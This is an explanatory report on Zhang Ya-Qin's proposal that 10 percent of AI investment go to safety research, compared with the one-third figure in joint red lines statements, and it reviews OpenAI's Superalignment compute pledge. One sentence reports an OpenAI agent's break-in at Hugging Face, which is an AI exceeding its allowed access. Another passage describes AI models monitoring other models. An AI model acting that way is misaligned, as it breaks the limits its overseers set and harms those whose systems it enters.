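The scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day of the meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which doesn't name them or report any commitment from them. Two weeks later, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke about AI at the same China Development Forum seminar as Zhang, but he revealed no new official position, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

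The newsletter gave more weight to the list of 24 signatories, which included Zhang Peng of the model developer Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of frontier AI. But the newsletter also noted that the statement had no binding requirements, so neither company had committed itself to anything. Western coverage, such as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, emphasized the famous names and the Cold War comparison.

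The Beijing statement's clearest influence has been on later campaigns. The Global Call's organisers cite it as a precedent, and their example of a red line against self-replication closely resembles the one in the statement. Zhang signed the call, as did Andrew Yao and Zhipu AI, which signed as Z.ai. The campaign asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but it leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats.

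In October 2025 Zhang also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The call goes further than anything in his 2024 paper, but it is compatible with his objection to a pause by a single company because the prohibition would apply to all companies.

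Official language has moved closer to the scientists' since then, but the evidence that they influenced it is weak. Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American research institute's memo collecting such remarks, quotes the speech without linking it to the Beijing lines. Some influence through personal contact is plausible, since Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, who all signed in Beijing, are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute.

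Some people use the phrase "red lines" for different concerns. At the Boao Forum in March 2025, Xue and another government adviser, Jiang Xiaojuan, called for stronger oversight of AI applications, and Xue wanted clear red lines. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that worries about job losses and data security prompted these calls. Jiang wanted close scrutiny of AI that simply replaces workers without improving a service. The Beijing lines do not cover the replacement of workers.

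International proposals in September 2026 were closer to the Beijing plan. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Both proposals resemble what Zhang and his colleagues had asked for, but many others had asked for similar things by then.

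On 23 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still urging governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within the next year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

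## How much should be spent on safety, and has anyone adopted the figure?

Regulators can't enforce red lines without a way to test for them, and much of the research needed to develop those tests still has to be done. Zhang wants at least 10 percent of investment in large models to go to research on their risks. In joint texts from 2023 and early 2024, he and others called for a third of research budgets. No government or company appears to have adopted either figure.

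### Ten percent and one third

Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that in late November 2023 Zhang was already asking for 10 percent of capital to go to safety, while Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had launched an AI company that July, asked for at least a fifth of researchers to work on it. In March 2024 Yicai reported Zhang as saying that developers should give 10 percent of their funds to studying risk. The Foundation's summary of the same session mentions more investment but no number, so Yicai is the only source for the figure in that talk, though the figure matches what Zhang had said before and what he wrote afterwards.

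The June 2024 paper is the fullest version of his proposal. It describes two kinds of research that could count towards the 10 percent. On the technical side, developers would consider risk from the start of a system's design and build models whose reasoning people can follow. On the policy side, researchers would work out regulations that meet ethical and legal standards, and try to prevent problems caused by differences between countries' rules.

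Zhang does not seem to have asked for a law to impose the share. His paper says that companies, foundations and research institutions "need to" (需要) spend the money, but this is only a recommendation. Without a law, a government could still apply the figure to its own foundations by changing how they divide their grants, but private companies would have to adopt it voluntarily.

The joint texts set a higher figure. In the Oxford statement, which CHAI published, the signatories called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The Beijing statement repeats the figure for both, as does *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science* by 25 experts, including Zhang. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *World leaders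 still need to wake up to AI risks*, his co-author Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto described the demand as a third for "safety and ethical use". An open letter in October 2023 had included the same demand, Mukherjee (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*.

| Date | Source of the figure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Oxford statement | At least a third | AI R&D |
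| Late November 2023 | Zhang | 10 percent | Capital |
| 11 March 2024 | Beijing statement | At least a third | AI R&D budget |
| 24 March 2024 | Zhang | 10 percent | Developers' funds |
| 20 May 2024 | *Science* paper | At least a third | AI R&D budget |
| 6 June 2024 | Zhang | 10 percent or more | Investment in large models |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | "A significant fraction" | Global AI R&D spending |

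Within about a month, Zhang put his name to the one-third figure three times and gave 10 percent on his own. He has not publicly explained the difference, so any explanation is conjecture. He may have thought 10 percent was the most that executives would consider. He may also have meant 10 percent of a larger total, since investment in large models can include much besides research.

The Venice statement, which Zhang also signed, no longer includes the one-third figure. Its signatories proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI R&D. The money would go to independent researchers, partly to develop ways of checking what developers and governments say about their systems. This differs from the earlier demand because a company could not meet it by hiring more safety staff of its own. Tsinghua University's *Western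 and Chinese scientists* (2024), a summary carried by Zhang's institute, mentions more funding but gives no figure. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* site's summary of the later Shanghai statement and Tsinghua IIIS's summary of the later London statement do not mention a spending share.

### A worked example

Zhang's 10 percent applies to all investment in large models, while the one-third figure applies only to R&D, so the two are closer than they look. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company invests 10 billion yuan in large models in a year, with 6 billion going to R&D and the rest to sales and data centres for its customers. Zhang's 10 percent would be 1 billion yuan, and a third of the R&D would be 2 billion. The second amount is twice the first, although a third is more than three times 10 percent.

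If only 2 billion of the 10 billion were R&D, a third of it would be about 670 million, less than the 1 billion Zhang's demand would require. The two amounts are equal when R&D makes up 30 percent of investment. But Zhang does not say whether "investment" includes data centres. If he meant only research spending, his 10 percent would come to 600 million in the original example.

The definition of safety research matters as much as the total. Suppose the company's R&D budget includes 300 million for studying deception and other dangerous behaviour in models, 500 million for training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 400 million for developing content filters and defences against hackers.

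| What counts as safety research | Amount (yuan) | Share of all investment | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of dangerous behaviour only | 300 million | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| The above, plus training models to obey and refuse | 800 million | 8 percent | 13 percent |
| The above, plus filters and defences | 1.2 billion | 12 percent | 20 percent |

The company passes Zhang's test only under the broadest of the three definitions, even though its activities are the same in each case. It fails the one-third test under all three.

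In China a company could choose the broadest definition in good faith. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so it covers human control over AI, content control and protection from hackers. Jeff Ding of George Washington University told Sixth Tone that policy documents and industry papers sometimes leave the intended meaning unclear. Zhang asks in his paper for money for "risk research" (风险研究) and says the technical part should ensure the *anquan* of AI systems, but he defines neither term.

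### Objections to a fixed share

A company that has to report spending 10 percent on safety will be tempted to count work it already does. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, said that nearly 20 percent of its technical staff for large models worked on ethics. By that measure, Ant was already at nearly twice Zhang's minimum. The figure may be accurate, but outsiders could not check it.

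The obvious remedy is a published definition and an outside auditor. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written a model AI law, not an official draft, that could lead to both. It would give developers tax credits for safety and governance work, so tax officials would have to decide what qualifies and examine the claims. But the credits would also give companies more reason to relabel other work as safety work.

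Work that serves both safety and commercial purposes is harder to classify. Training a model to do what its user intends, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. When critics accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered that they wanted rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". A company that takes that view can count much of its ordinary testing as safety work.

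A fixed share is cheaper for companies because some safety work also improves their products. If half of a company's safety spending does, a 10 percent rule effectively costs it about 5 percent. But the company would probably have done that half anyway, so the rule funds less new research than it seems to. Zhang might not mind, since his paper calls for merging development and governance.

Another objection is that a share measures money rather than results. One company might make its models safe with 3 percent of its budget while another wastes 10 percent. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, another co-author of the *Science* paper, argues that the right regulation would give companies an economic reason to move resources into safety. On this view, regulators should set a standard for results, and companies will then spend money on safety to meet it.

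That is probably the better approach where regulators know what result to demand, but often they don't. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that despite growing awareness, "we still don't know how to solve these safety problems". Money for research is one of the few things a government can ask for before it has a reliable test. Standards would also do little for academics, who have no product to get approved. Fu estimated that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding for it, especially from industry.

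Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who sat on the same panel as Zhang in March 2024, said that misusing AI is cheap and guarding against its risks is expensive. According to the Foundation's summary, he even said that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might cause. That would be a reason not to pay for prevention, but he went on to recommend more safety research, so he more likely meant that prevention costs far more than misuse.

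### The nuclear comparison

The joint texts give no basis for the one-third figure, and Zhang Ya-Qin gives none for his 10 percent. The closest to a justification comes from Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who compared AI with nuclear power at a panel in Beijing in March 2024. He said he had heard at a closed meeting that 95 percent of R&D spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety, and asked whether 10 or 15 percent should not then go to safety in AI, which might also lead to human extinction. Bit Wise published a translation of his remarks in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024).

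Zhang Hongjiang returned to the comparison in his September 2026 interview with Yicai. He recalled that a Berkeley professor had asked participants at the first IDAIS meeting what share of research funding for nuclear plants goes to safety. This time the reporter guessed 95 percent. Zhang replied that nuclear plants cannot be allowed to go wrong, and that the single accident at Chernobyl had brought decades of disaster.

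He said in 2024 that he believed the 95 percent figure, but he named no source for it. The reporter's guess adds no support, since it may have come from his earlier remark. Even if the figure is right, designing a reactor is hard to separate from making it safe, so the same definition problem applies. Nuclear companies spend heavily on safety because regulators will not license a reactor without it. The comparison therefore supports strict licensing at least as well as it supports a fixed share, and it gives no reason for AI to stop at 10 or 15 percent.

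Zhang Hongjiang did not repeat those percentages in 2026. He said that funding for AI safety research was far from enough and that developers should start now to shift effort from extending what models can do to testing whether they are reliable and safe.

### What companies and governments spend

Leading AI companies in China and the United States do not appear to publish the share of their budgets that goes to safety research. The available estimates are rough, and most date from 2024. The University of Oxford's announcement puts safety at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, a count of papers, not money. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, put safety's share at 1 percent of the world's resources in July 2024, according to Sun (2024). If either figure is roughly right, Zhang's 10 percent would mean several times as much safety research as there was then.

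Public money was scarce as well. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. According to a Concordia AI assessment reported by Sixth Tone, the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research as of January 2024. However, funders had just announced a new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI.

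In July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) described research on AI and cybersecurity as fragmented across governments, philanthropies and borders, with no shared overview of who funds what. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had allocated more than $10 million in nearly three years. The members surely spend far more on their own, but this pooled sum is small for six companies of their size. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of computing just to investigate its agent's break-in at Hugging Face.

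In August 2026 OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring, in which AI models watch other models during training and testing, would add about 20 percent to the computing involved. The Next Web put the figure in its headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that it applies only to the computing being monitored. If the monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's total computing, for example, monitoring would add 5 percent to that total. Zhang probably would not count this toward his proposed minimum, because monitoring is a running expense and not research. The expense is still substantial, and Heath suspects that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded.

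### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI had come closer than any other leading developer to promising a fixed share. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the OpenAI team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's computing budget never came close to the promised level. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation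 put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce in any case. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large allocation at the end. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing grew tenfold by the fourth year, the whole amount promised would equal 2 percent of it. Zhang's 10 percent proposal has the same weakness, because he names neither a period nor a way of measuring the share.

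### Reactions to Zhang's figure

Hardly anyone in China had proposed a minimum share of spending for AI safety before late 2023. By the following spring, Zhang, Lee and Zhang Hongjiang had all proposed figures between 10 and 20 percent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that Chinese and foreign scientists already seemed to agree somewhat on the importance of the risks, and that the next step was "concrete action".

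Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, suggested in late 2023 that the United States and China discuss raising the share of government and industry research funding that goes to safety and governance rather than capabilities. Neither government seems to have adopted this as a target.

Zhang's own number has drawn almost no response. Yicai opened its report of the March 2024 talk with it, and Sixth Tone mentioned it in half a sentence. No official or company appears to have publicly accepted the figure or argued against it. One likely reason is that a recommendation without a definition or a deadline commits nobody to anything, so nobody needs to oppose it. The figure was still 10 percent in the *China Economic Times* interview of November 2026, three years after he first gave it.
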